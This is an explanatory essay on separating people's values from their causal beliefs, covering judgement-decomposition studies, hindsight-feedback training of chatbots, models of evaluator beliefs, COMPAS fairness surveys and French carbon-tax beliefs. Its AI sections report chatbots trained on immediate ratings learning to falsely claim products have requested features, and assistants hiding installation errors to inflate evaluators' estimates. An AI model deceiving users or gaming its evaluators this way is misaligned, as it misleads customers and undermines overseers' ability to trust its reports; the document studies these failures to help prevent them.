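Researchers can't look up how good a job offer is for a particular person, so studies of value judgements mostly test whether people give the same answers twice. They usually compare holistic judgements, in which a person scores an option as a whole, with decomposed ones, in which the person scores each feature and rates its importance, and a formula adds up the results.

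Adding scores tends to produce smaller errors than multiplying them. If a person scores four equally important features and each score is typically off by 10 points, the average is typically off by only 5, provided the errors are independent. But if a good mood raises every score by 10 points, the average also rises by 10. Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991), in *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, worked out how such errors affect the total and when splitting a judgement into parts makes it more consistent. Ravinder (1992), in *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, then tested two groups of people, one judging options with three features and the other with five. Both groups' decomposed judgements contained significantly less random error than their holistic ones.

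More consistent scores don't guarantee more consistent choices. In *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, Cho (1992) had people evaluate six imaginary jobs twice, two weeks apart, using anything from a single overall score to twelve specific features. The more features they used, the less their scores changed between sessions, although each increase helped less than the one before. But the correlation between the two sessions did not improve significantly, and Cho concludes that splitting the evaluation into more features may not make people's order of preference any more consistent. One possible reason is that averaging many features pushes all the scores towards the middle. If the gap between two jobs shrinks from 20 points to 6 while the typical error shrinks from 10 to 3, the person is just as likely to reverse their order.

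Whether splitting helps can therefore depend on what researchers measure. Morera and Budescu (1998), in *A Psychometric Analysis of the Divide-and-Conquer Principle in Multicriteria Decision-Making*, studied two popular methods, including the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which builds scores from comparisons between pairs of items. When they measured how stable people's rankings were over time, the results for this method went against the principle that splitting helps. Yet Morera and Budescu (2001), in *Random error reduction in analytic hierarchies*, found less random error in decomposed judgements than in holistic ones with the same method. *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (1997) also compared people's judgements with an objective criterion, and again found that the case for splitting depended on the measure.

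Splitting can also distort the values themselves. Cho describes an experiment in which some people judged cars by four features, while others used a list of five because the researcher had split cost per mile into depreciation and running costs. People with the longer list gave the two costs more total weight than the others gave cost per mile. The participants had chosen which list to use, so the groups may have differed to begin with, but a later experiment also found that splitting a feature raised its total weight. On the forum, a questionnaire that listed lost reach for charities separately from lost reach for individuals could raise Cara's 40 points without any change in what she cares about.

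### Raters who judge proxies

People who compare chatbot answers often have to rely on proxies such as length, politeness or citations, because they can't see whether an answer will help the person who asked. A rater who cares about truth might weight citations by the relative importance of truth, giving them nearly as much weight as truth itself, even if they know that citations are only a weak sign of it. A system trained on these ratings would learn to add citations.

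In these experiments, people overvalue the proxy before any reward-learning formula is applied. This differs from the conflation of means and ends in reward learning, where people may value a promising state correctly and the error comes from how the formula interprets their judgments. The Alignment Theorem shows that people's goals can be recovered even when their beliefs are false, but it assumes that they compare clips by the futures they imagine, and a rater who relies on relative importance may not imagine a future at all.

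Hiring more raters reduces random error but not a bias that nearly everyone shares. If each rater's answer is typically off by 20 points at random, the average of 400 independent answers is off by about 1. If all 400 also overrate a proxy by 20 points, the average is still about 20 points too high. The findings on proxies therefore matter more than the findings on consistency for a developer with many raters. The opposite may be true for an assistant like Alice's, which learns from only one person.

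The participants in these experiments judged imaginary jobs, pollution policies and trivia, and nobody trained a system on their answers. The results make it likely that raters sometimes overweight proxies, but they can't show how much of that bias would remain after training. They also don't cover proxies that fail for other reasons, as when a health-care algorithm uses cost to measure illness.

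A direct test would need people whose values the researchers already know. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, did this by training people to evaluate outcomes according to someone else's values, then checking how well they expressed those values by choosing, rating and matching. An AI developer could teach raters a set of values and a set of causal facts. One group would compare the system's outputs in the usual way, and another would predict what each output would lead to and rate how good that would be. The developer could train one system on each group's answers and score both systems against the values it had taught. Repeating the test with raters who had learned false causal facts would show how inaccurate people's predictions can be before asking for them separately does more harm than good.

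## Training language models on feedback given after consequences are shown

A rater who can't tell whether an answer will help someone has to rely on proxies such as its length or citations. A developer could instead collect hindsight feedback, which is a rating that a person gives after seeing the real or simulated consequences of an AI system's advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on hindsight feedback and compared them with chatbots trained on judgments made at the end of the conversation.

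### The forecast inside a rating

A customer might ask a shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot recommends one, and the shop asks the customer to rate the service out of five before they have seen the television. The rating therefore depends on how well they expect the purchase to turn out. It combines a value (how much they want a sharp picture at a low price) with a causal belief (that buying this television will give them that).

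That belief comes mostly from the chatbot, which can persuade a customer that a television has 8K, whereas a robot on a grid can't persuade people that the grid wraps around. The bootstrapped return leaves out this influence because it assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same whatever the system does. If training rewards high ratings, a chatbot can earn them either by giving better advice or by making customers more optimistic. When no television in the shop has 8K, a customer who is told that one does will be happier, until it is delivered, than a customer who is told the truth. Training can produce such false claims without anyone intending it, because it strengthens whatever kinds of answer received higher ratings.

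*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, measured the effect. They varied what a chatbot's product information showed about the feature a customer wanted, and counted how often the chatbot claimed that the product had it:

| Product information | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training on immediate feedback |
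|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated the chatbot's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had mainly made it less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. Better product information would therefore do little to correct such a chatbot.

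### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define two ways to value the outcome of a conversation:

foresight value = sum over states of P(state | the person's belief) × EU(state)

hindsight value = sum over states of P(state | the world model) × EU(state)

A state is a way the world might be when the conversation ends, such as the television having or not having 8K. EU(state) is the total utility the person can expect from that state, given what they go on to do. The foresight value uses the person's probabilities after the conversation, while the hindsight value uses probabilities from a world model, a program that predicts what happens next.

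A chatbot's claims can raise the foresight value even though the television stays the same. If the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input, those claims can't change the model's probabilities. The advice still affects the hindsight value through what the customer buys, as it should.

In the shopping experiments, a customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature gets −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1. If the customer requires 8K, no television has it and the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the chatbot instead leaves the customer 95 per cent sure that the cheapest television has 8K, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05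 × (−1) = 0.9, but a world model with the true specifications gives a hindsight value of −1. The lie therefore scores higher than the honest answer when training uses foresight values, and lower when it uses hindsight values.

Some consequences take a long time to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see N steps of the future, the steps they don't see can shift a comparison by at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward per step and γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is 18 if evaluators see none of the future, 2.2 if they see 20 steps, and less than 0.1 if they see 50. The limit doesn't account for mistakes in simulating the steps they do see.

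### How the training works

Liang and colleagues built their training data in four steps:

1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement, such as 8K, talks to the chatbots of two different shops.
2. After each conversation, the customer chooses one of three products or buys nothing.
3. The world model simulates the outcome, for example by revealing whether the product meets the requirement.
4. An evaluator considers the conversations and the outcomes together, and picks the shop that gave the better service.

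In the comparison group, the evaluator chose without seeing the outcomes. In both groups, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave the feedback in place of people and also served as the world model.

The chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. Each customer had three options, each with a price and eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot could see all this information, but the customer had to ask for it. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 preference pairs for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the chatbots on 1,200 further scenarios.

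They used two common training methods. PPO uses a learned reward function, as is usual in RLHF, while DPO adjusts the chatbot directly to favour the preferred answers. The results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task were as follows, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction at the end of the chat | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
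| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback left customers almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been much better off buying nothing. Hindsight feedback raised utility to 0.18, only slightly better than buying nothing. For restaurant and course advice from Llama-3-8B, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction while reducing true utility, and hindsight feedback raised true utility.

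The effects also extended beyond the training task. Llama-3-8B, trained only on shopping, was then tested on recognising made-up answers to questions. Its accuracy fell from 57 to 50 per cent after training with immediate feedback, and was 58 per cent with hindsight feedback.

### Testing the chatbots on people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. In each of 10 shopping scenarios, 10 people used the RLHF chatbot and 10 used the hindsight-trained one. The researchers gave each person a requirement for a product feature. Participants could ask about that feature and the price, received answers that the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. After a first rating, buyers found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return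 the product.

| | RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots were equally good. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, so a satisfied customer was some evidence of a good purchase, but the correlation was not significant for the RLHF chatbot.

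The requirements stayed the same between the two ratings, and the only new information was about the product. The 1.09-point fall in the RLHF chatbot's rating is therefore good evidence that mistaken forecasts had inflated the first rating.

### Replacing forecasts instead of asking for them

Hindsight simulation keeps people's forecasts out of the objective, but it doesn't record them. The forum platform could show Ana and Ben the same simulated month of discussion under demotion. They would give it the same rating, because they differ only in what they expect demotion to do. Cara would still rate it lower because of the lost reach. These ratings would reflect values much more cleanly than votes do. But Ben might expect demotion to fail because it causes resentment, and his rating wouldn't tell the platform this. If the simulator left resentment out, nobody would have a reason to add it.

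The experiments also made the values easy to find, because the researchers assigned each requirement. This let them calculate true utility, but they couldn't test whether the method recovers what people want for themselves. For example, someone who asks for an 8K television may want 8K only because they expect to enjoy films more, and they can't learn whether they will just by finding out that the television has it.

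Even after seeing an outcome, people have to guess what would have happened otherwise. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only a suitable $950 model, which the customer bought, although a $770 model would also have been suitable. In this version of the training, customers learned only about the product they bought, so the evaluator could not see that a cheaper one would have done. Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots with "oracle hindsight", which reveals everything. Revealing the alternatives is possible when a shop has three dishwashers, but much harder when the alternative is a conversation someone never had.

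### Who vouches for the simulator

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight simulation can work even with an inaccurate simulator, because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. To test this, they replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training, Llama-2-7B. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

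This argument covers what a chatbot says about an action, but not which action it recommends. If the simulator overrates an action, the chatbot learns to recommend it, and more thorough training makes the problem worse by favoring the actions that the simulator overrates most. For example, if twenty actions are all worth 0 and the simulator's estimate of each is typically off by 10 points, independently of the others, the best-looking action will seem to be worth about 19 points.

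The simulator had few chances to make mistakes in the shopping task because it could look up the answer in a table of product features. No such table can show whether confronting a friend will save the friendship. To simulate the consequences of that kind of advice, a simulator would need its own causal model, and that model's mistakes would affect the objective without anyone having stated them as beliefs.

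It would also have to predict how people respond to advice, including mistaken people. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested language models that played students with a particular misconception. The simulated students responded in almost the same way whether or not the feedback addressed that misconception. Models that were better at solving the problems tended to correct themselves instead of staying in character, so a more capable model may not simulate a confused customer any better.

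Liang and colleagues compared their simulated evaluator with 30 people in each of 10 scenarios, and it chose the same shop as the majority every time. That is encouraging, but an evaluator that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match all 10 about 6 per cent of the time. A majority vote also doesn't show how much the 30 people disagreed.

Real outcomes would be a stronger check. Liang and colleagues used simulation because exposing people to the consequences of bad advice is practically and ethically difficult. But a shop's customers already experience the consequences of their purchases, so the shop could ask some of them for a second rating a month after delivery and compare those ratings with the ones it expected based on its simulator.

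### Modelling what evaluators believe the system did

Evaluators can also be wrong about what an AI system has already done. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an assistant installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. If an installation fails, the assistant can hide the error message. The evaluator then has to guess what happened:

score of a log = sum over possible events of P(events | log) × value of the events

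The usual training procedure treats this score as if the evaluator had seen the actual events, so it trains the assistant to produce logs that look good. Lang and colleagues examine cases where this leads to worse behaviour than training on the evaluator's true values would. They prove that in these cases, if the same events always produce the same log, the assistant must have at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, where the assistant makes the evaluator overestimate its performance more than the best assistant would. The other is overjustification, where the assistant does worse work to stop the evaluator underestimating it. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they have done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

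A developer who knows P(events | log) can try to infer the evaluator's values from the scores, but this doesn't always work. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had turned off error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two equally likely and scores the log at 5, leaving the messages on could be worth 10 and turning them off 0, or the other way round. Lang and colleagues compared the usual method with one that takes the evaluator's beliefs into account, using four small problems and a simulated evaluator. The usual method never found the best behaviour, while the other found it in three cases, one of which they attributed to luck.

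People are unlikely to assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe a belief as a list of features that the evaluator thinks are present, each with a strength. In one of their examples, a developer knows which features a child notices in four stories, and the child scores each story:

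| Features the child notices | Score |
|---|---|
| Rule-breaking (1), moral lessons (1) | −3 |
| Non-linear plot (1), moral lessons (1) | 1 |
| Scariness (1), moral lessons (1) | 0 |
| Non-linear plot (3), moral lessons (2) | 4 |

Subtracting twice the second score from the fourth leaves one unit of non-linear plot, worth 4 − 2 = 2. Moral lessons are then worth 1 − 2 = −1, rule-breaking −2 and scariness 1. The developer can recover all the child's values from four scores, as long as the developer is right about what the child noticed.

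In a second example, an evaluator reviews computer code and misses a security flaw. If they never notice a flaw in any of the samples, their scores contain no information about how much they mind flaws, and the system could even learn to add them. Spotting a flaw in one sample solves the problem, even if they still miss the flaw in another.

Dandekar and colleagues consider raters' beliefs about how well a system will perform after training. In their simulations, raters often do harm by assuming it will perform perfectly, as someone might when judging the fast route along a cliff.

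All this work depends on knowing what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to supply the list of features and estimate the beliefs. The model of the evaluator wouldn't have to be exact, but it would have to be able to express the evaluator's real beliefs and values. Their work is purely theoretical, and the proposal leaves open who would check that model too. It would be more direct to ask evaluators first what they think the system did, and then how good it was. This would also create the record of beliefs that hindsight simulation lacks.

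### Evidence from newer systems

Liang and colleagues trained two chatbots from 2023 and 2024, both small even for that time. The conference version, published in July 2026, reports the same three settings. Research on newer systems provides more evidence about the problem than about this remedy.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI systems that sought a relationship with the user to systems that avoided one. People felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive while talking to the relationship-seeking systems. This benefit faded over repeated sessions, and users' psychosocial health didn't improve. Ratings from the first few conversations would therefore have favoured a system that had no lasting benefit.

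In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later said they regretted it.

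This resembles the shopping experiment, where people approved first and regretted later. But nobody assigned users to different chatbots, and most users never report how things turned out. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may be high because short-term ratings are a poor guide to people's interests, or because people have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. A second rating, given after users see how their messages were received, could help distinguish these explanations. Users who had forecast badly should lower their rating, while those who wanted someone else to decide might not.

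## Surveys that trace disagreement to beliefs or to values

A platform with thousands of users can't interview them all about their votes, but it can add a few questions to a survey. If researchers ask people for a verdict and the beliefs behind it, they can check whether people who share the beliefs also share the verdict. They can then tell whether most disputes are about what demotion does, like Ana and Ben's, or about how much lost reach matters, like Ana and Cara's.

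### Ten facts about a defendant

The best-known survey of this kind concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges in parts of the United States use it when deciding whom to release on bail. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 people in the United States whether it is fair to use ten of the program's inputs. Of the 576, 196 were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the other 380 came from a survey firm's panel that roughly matched the population in gender, education and politics.

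For each input, participants read a sample question from the COMPAS questionnaire and rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that using the information was fair. They also rated how far the input had each of eight properties. Three of these don't concern causes: whether the information is relevant to the decision, whether anyone can assess it reliably, and whether it is private. The other five are causal:

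- A person can change it by making a choice.
- It can cause a person to breach bail.
- Using it can cause a vicious cycle.
- Using it can harm groups that the law protects.
- Belonging to such a group can cause it.

The researchers had tested this list in a pilot survey, where people chose reasons for their verdicts. Fewer than 3 per cent of the answers gave a reason that wasn't on the list.

Participants in the main survey agreed about some inputs and split over others, as the verdicts of the Mechanical Turk workers show:

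| Input | Sample question | Fair | Unfair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | Is the charge a misdemeanour or a felony? | 95% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Substance abuse | Did you use hard drugs as a juvenile? | 68% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Personality | Can you "sweet talk" people? | 46% | 44% | 0.14 |
| Criminal attitudes | Does a hungry person have a right to steal? | 40% | 51% | 0.15 |
| Education | What were your usual grades in high school? | 21% | 71% | 0.29 |

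The last column comes from a standard formula, in which p is the share of people who give each answer:

agreement = 1 + [sum over answers of p × ln(p)] / ln(number of possible answers)

Agreement is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if people divide evenly among all the answers. The table groups the answers into fair, neutral and unfair.

Agreement was below 0.5 on every input for all five causal properties, whereas relevance, reliability and privacy each scored above 0.5 on at least some inputs. A score just below 0.5 can still reflect a large majority, because with three possible answers, a score of 0.5 requires about 84 per cent of people to choose the same one if the rest divide evenly. But on the two properties that concern protected groups, agreement was below 0.2, and people were divided.

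### One rule for everyone

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tried to predict each verdict from the same person's eight ratings. They used a single rule with the same weights for everyone. It multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability, much as the earlier formula did with Ben's and Cara's scores. They fitted the rule to half of the data and tested it on the other half, where it predicted 88 per cent of verdicts correctly for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87 per cent for the panel. They counted neutral verdicts as fair, so always guessing "fair" would have been right about 57 per cent of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers.

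If people weighed the properties very differently, one set of weights would not predict their verdicts so well. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues therefore conclude that people largely share their moral reasoning and disagree mostly about the facts, particularly about causes. They also tested the rule on people whose answers they had not used to fit it. The predicted verdicts split on much the same inputs as the real ones. Because the weights were the same for everyone, the predicted splits could come only from differences in the ratings. The researchers hope that data can settle the facts and surveys can supply the weights. Denver separated facts from weights in much the same way in a dispute over police bullets, which the next section covers.

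In the forum example, suppose a researcher asks all three users how demotion would affect civility, and predicts that those who expect a clear gain will vote for it and the others will not. The prediction is right for Ana, who expects a gain of 0.3, and for Ben, who expects none. It is wrong for Cara, who expects the same gain as Ana but votes against demotion. A rule like this can be right 88 per cent of the time only if people like Cara are fairly rare.

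That conclusion depends on which questions the researcher asks. If the researcher also asked whether demotion is a proportionate response to angry posts, Cara would say no. A rule that used this answer would predict her vote correctly, and the researcher would mistake her concern about lost reach for a factual belief.

### Whether the ratings are beliefs

"Relevant for making this decision" is a question of the same kind. Someone who thinks courts should never hold a defendant's school grades against them may call the grades irrelevant even if they predict crime. The wording matters because relevance had by far the strongest connection with the verdicts. Each extra point of relevance multiplied the odds of a "fair" verdict by 2.47, compared with 1.29 for each extra point on causing a breach of bail. Suppose one person is equally likely to call an input fair or unfair. A second person who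 rates it three points higher on relevance, and the same on everything else, has about a 94 per cent chance of calling it fair. If the three-point difference were on causing a breach of bail instead, the chance would be about 68 per cent.

People agreed least about the two properties concerning protected groups, but these had no significant connection with verdicts about fairness once the researchers controlled for the other properties. Disagreement about them therefore can't explain much of the disagreement about fairness. Causal beliefs may still affect the verdicts by changing what people consider relevant. For example, a person who thinks that bad company leads to crime will probably consider a defendant's friends relevant. The survey can't separate the effect of such beliefs from that of moral judgments about what courts should consider.

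People may also adjust their ratings to suit a judgment they have already made about fairness. To check for this, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues ran a second pilot survey that asked about the eight properties but not about fairness. The ratings had nearly the same distribution as in the main survey. On a measure that is zero for identical distributions, the difference was below 0.1 for 90 per cent of the questions and below 0.14 for the rest. This is good evidence that asking about fairness didn't change the ratings much. But people who read about a program that helps decide who stays in jail can form an opinion of it without being asked, and that opinion could have influenced the ratings in both surveys.

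The rule was also least accurate on the verdicts where differences in values would be easiest to see. It misclassified only 1 per cent of the "completely fair" verdicts and 6 per cent of the "completely unfair" ones, but 33 per cent of the neutral verdicts and 36 per cent of the "slightly unfair" ones. These last two groups accounted for about 17 per cent of the Mechanical Turk workers' verdicts but about half of the errors. If an input seems relevant, reliable and harmless, people who weigh those considerations quite differently will all call it fair. Their weights matter only when the considerations conflict, and people probably give more lukewarm verdicts in those cases. The overall accuracy could therefore hide a good deal of disagreement about values.

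None of these data show that changing a belief would change a verdict, because the researchers only observed which ratings and verdicts went together. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) comes closer because it reports an experiment. People rated bail decisions as less fair after reading an explicit statement about injustice in them. The effects were small, accounting for 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in the ratings. A similar statement about hiring lowered only the ratings of how fair the procedure was. Calling a practice unjust also passes a verdict on it, so a test of factual beliefs would have to give people only the figures.

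### Other decisions and other people

*The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach and Wright, 2021) surveyed 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers about six kinds of decision: bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance rates, loans and unemployment aid. One version of the survey replaced the relevance question with one about whether using an input makes the decision more accurate. With some exceptions, answers to this question predicted verdicts better than any combination of the other seven properties.

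This partly answers the worry about relevance, because a developer can test whether school grades improve a program's predictions. The belief that using an input makes decisions more accurate is a causal belief about an action, even if the input itself causes nothing. People can still adjust their answer to fit their verdict on the input, and evidence may be hard to get because courts have records of arrests, not crimes. But Albach's result suggests that many disputes about inputs are about how well they predict, which is a narrower question than what causes crime and easier to answer.

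Albach also found that a rule fitted to one kind of decision predicted verdicts about another with around 80 per cent accuracy. People therefore seem to reason about loans much as they do about bail, though they may not consider the same information fair in both. *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021) compared several services and found that people's views of fairness changed with the decision at stake, sometimes in unexpected ways. Both findings can be true, because people may think that a fact about someone improves one decision but not another.

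*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2022) reports that Albach and Wright tested 4,536 possible links between respondents' demographic characteristics and their answers, and found only 21 to be significant. Politics, which Albach and Wright had not examined, mattered more. In a survey of 329 people about eight facts used in bail decisions, fairness ratings on a seven-point scale rose by 0.24 points with each step from very liberal to very conservative on a five-point scale, a difference of about one point between the two ends. Yet people across the political spectrum ranked the eight facts in almost the same order. Respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile records 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than others did.

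These differences could come from beliefs or from values. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite research showing that American conservatives are more likely than liberals to attribute crime and poverty to individual choices and less likely to attribute them to society. This difference in causal beliefs could explain why conservatives find it fairer to use a person's record. But conservatives might also hold people more strictly responsible for the same choices. Someone who has attended a bail hearing may have learned what happens to defendants or may have come to care more about them. The researchers could have found out which by asking these participants to rate the eight properties as well.

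Shared reasoning in these surveys may also reflect a shared culture. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviews 39 studies of how people judge the fairness of algorithmic decisions. At least 23 took place in the United States, and only one each in South Korea and China. A developer whose system serves many countries should not assume that one set of weights will suit them all.

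### A tax that most people would gain from

Policy surveys can go further than the COMPAS surveys when the researchers know which beliefs are true. Douenne and Fabre (2020) surveyed 3,002 people in France in February and March 2019 for *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*. A few months earlier, the Yellow Vests had begun mass protests against rising fuel prices, and the government had frozen its carbon tax. The survey described an additional tax of €50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which would raise the price of petrol by 11 cents a litre. The government would return all the revenue equally, paying each adult €110 a year. Ten per cent of respondents approved and 70 per cent disapproved.

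Douenne and Fabre asked people what they expected from the tax, and compared the answers with estimates from official data on household spending:

| Belief | Share who held it | Estimate from official data |
|---|---|---|
| My household would gain money | 14% | 70% of households would gain |
| The poorest households would gain | 19% | They would gain more than richer ones |
| The tax would reduce pollution and fight climate change | 17% | It would cut French emissions by about 0.8% |

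The first two beliefs concern questions with clear answers, and most people got them wrong. Poor households spend a larger share of their income on fuel than rich ones but less money in total, so an equal payment to everyone leaves most poor households better off.

The third belief, that the tax would be ineffective, is harder to call a mistake. Many people who held it still expected the tax to reduce fuel use considerably. Douenne and Fabre suggest that these people thought a national tax of this size was too small to make a difference to climate change. A cut of 0.8 per cent in French emissions is about 0.01 per cent of the world total, so someone could have known the exact figure and still said the tax would be ineffective. The word "effective", like "relevant", combines a forecast with a standard for what counts as enough.

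### Testing whether beliefs change support

People who expect to gain from a tax may differ from others in many ways, so comparing the two groups' support for it would not show how the expectation affects support. Douenne and Fabre therefore varied the expectation at random. They described a version of the tax that paid the money only to people below an income limit, and changed the limit from person to person. Someone whose income was higher than that of 35 per cent of the population was equally likely to see a version that paid the bottom 40 per cent, which included them, or the bottom 30 per cent, which did not.

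The effect of the belief is then a ratio:

effect of the belief = change in acceptance due to eligibility / change in belief due to eligibility

For example, suppose eligibility leads 12 more people in every 100 to believe they wouldn't lose money, and 7 more in every 100 to accept the tax. If eligibility affects acceptance only through this belief, the belief raises acceptance by about 58 percentage points (7/12) among the people whom eligibility convinced.

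Douenne and Fabre count everyone who didn't answer "no" as accepting the tax. By this measure, they estimated that believing one wouldn't lose from the tax raised acceptance by 57 percentage points. In a second test, they gave many respondents a personal estimate of their gain or loss, based on their heating, home and car. They then compared people whose estimated gains were just above zero with people just below it, who received the opposite message, and found an effect of 52 points.

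These large effects are good evidence that many opponents would judge the tax differently if they expected a different result. But people who are ineligible may find the scheme unfair as well as expect to lose by it, so part of the 57 points could reflect a value. The second test avoids this problem because everyone in it considered the same scheme.

The evidence about effectiveness is less precise. Douenne and Fabre told randomly chosen respondents that scientists agree a carbon tax would reduce pollution. This raised the share who thought the tax might be effective by only about 5 percentage points. From this and a similar message about climate change, they estimated that believing in the tax's effectiveness raised acceptance by 48 points, but the data are consistent with anything from about 3 to 93. They had no such test for the belief that the tax would help the poor, because telling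 people so didn't convince them.

Douenne and Fabre also estimated that 90 per cent of people would approve of the tax if everyone believed it was effective and fair to the poor, and all the households that would gain from it knew they would gain. This figure is much less reliable than the others because it comes from comparing people who already held these beliefs with people who didn't. Douenne and Fabre's own results suggest that supporters of the tax tend to adopt favourable beliefs about it, in which case the comparison exaggerates how much the beliefs increase support.

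### When people reject good news

Correcting people's beliefs proved difficult. Each personal estimate came with a statement that it was right for five out of six households. Among people who would gain but had expected to lose, only 12 per cent came to believe that they would gain. Among those who had expected to gain but learned that they would probably lose, 82 per cent accepted this. People who disapproved of the tax were 16 percentage points less likely than its supporters to make a justified correction, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between them.

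Douenne and Fabre interpret this as motivated reasoning, or judging evidence by whether it supports the conclusion one wants. They draw on legal scholar Dan Kahan's idea of cultural cognition, that people's factual beliefs on contested issues often follow the values of the groups they belong to. Kahan doesn't attribute this to a lack of intelligence, since one person's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate but can make their friends trust them less. People who reason well should then be especially good at defending their group's position. Consistent with this, the gap in how well supporters and opponents of the French tax corrected their beliefs was wider among the more educated.

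If Kahan is right, asking about beliefs and values separately doesn't produce independent answers. In the expected utility formula, P would partly depend on U, because people's expectations of an action would follow from what they and their friends already think of it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' conclusion would also be in doubt, because people could appear to disagree about facts and agree about morals when a moral disagreement had shaped their view of the facts. If the platform corrected one mistaken forecast, a user could defend the same vote with another.

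People with no motive to protect a conclusion can also respond unequally to good and bad news. Suppose one person is 95 per cent sure that the tax will cost them money, and then hears that they would probably gain. If they treat this message as five times likelier for a household that gains than for one that loses, then by the laws of probability they should raise their chance of gaining from 5 per cent to about 21 per cent, and still expect to lose. Another person is 60 per cent sure of gaining and hears equally strong evidence that they would lose. They should now put the chance of losing at about 77 per cent. Both have responded correctly, but only the second changes their answer about whether they will gain or lose.

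Douenne and Fabre tried to rule this out. They allowed for how much money each person had expected to gain or lose, and opponents still corrected their beliefs less well. But the survey didn't measure how sure people were that they would gain or lose. Douenne and Fabre also looked at the people with the largest estimated gains and losses, for whom the estimate was right 99 per cent of the time. These people responded much as others did, so they weren't rejecting the estimate because they knew better, though they could still have been sincerely overconfident.

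Distrust could have the same effect. A person who suspects researchers of promoting the tax would expect them to promise gains whether or not the gains were real. Such a person could reasonably ignore good news from them and believe bad news. The final version of the study, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), is accordingly more cautious and describes the results as consistent with distrust, uncertainty or motivated reasoning.

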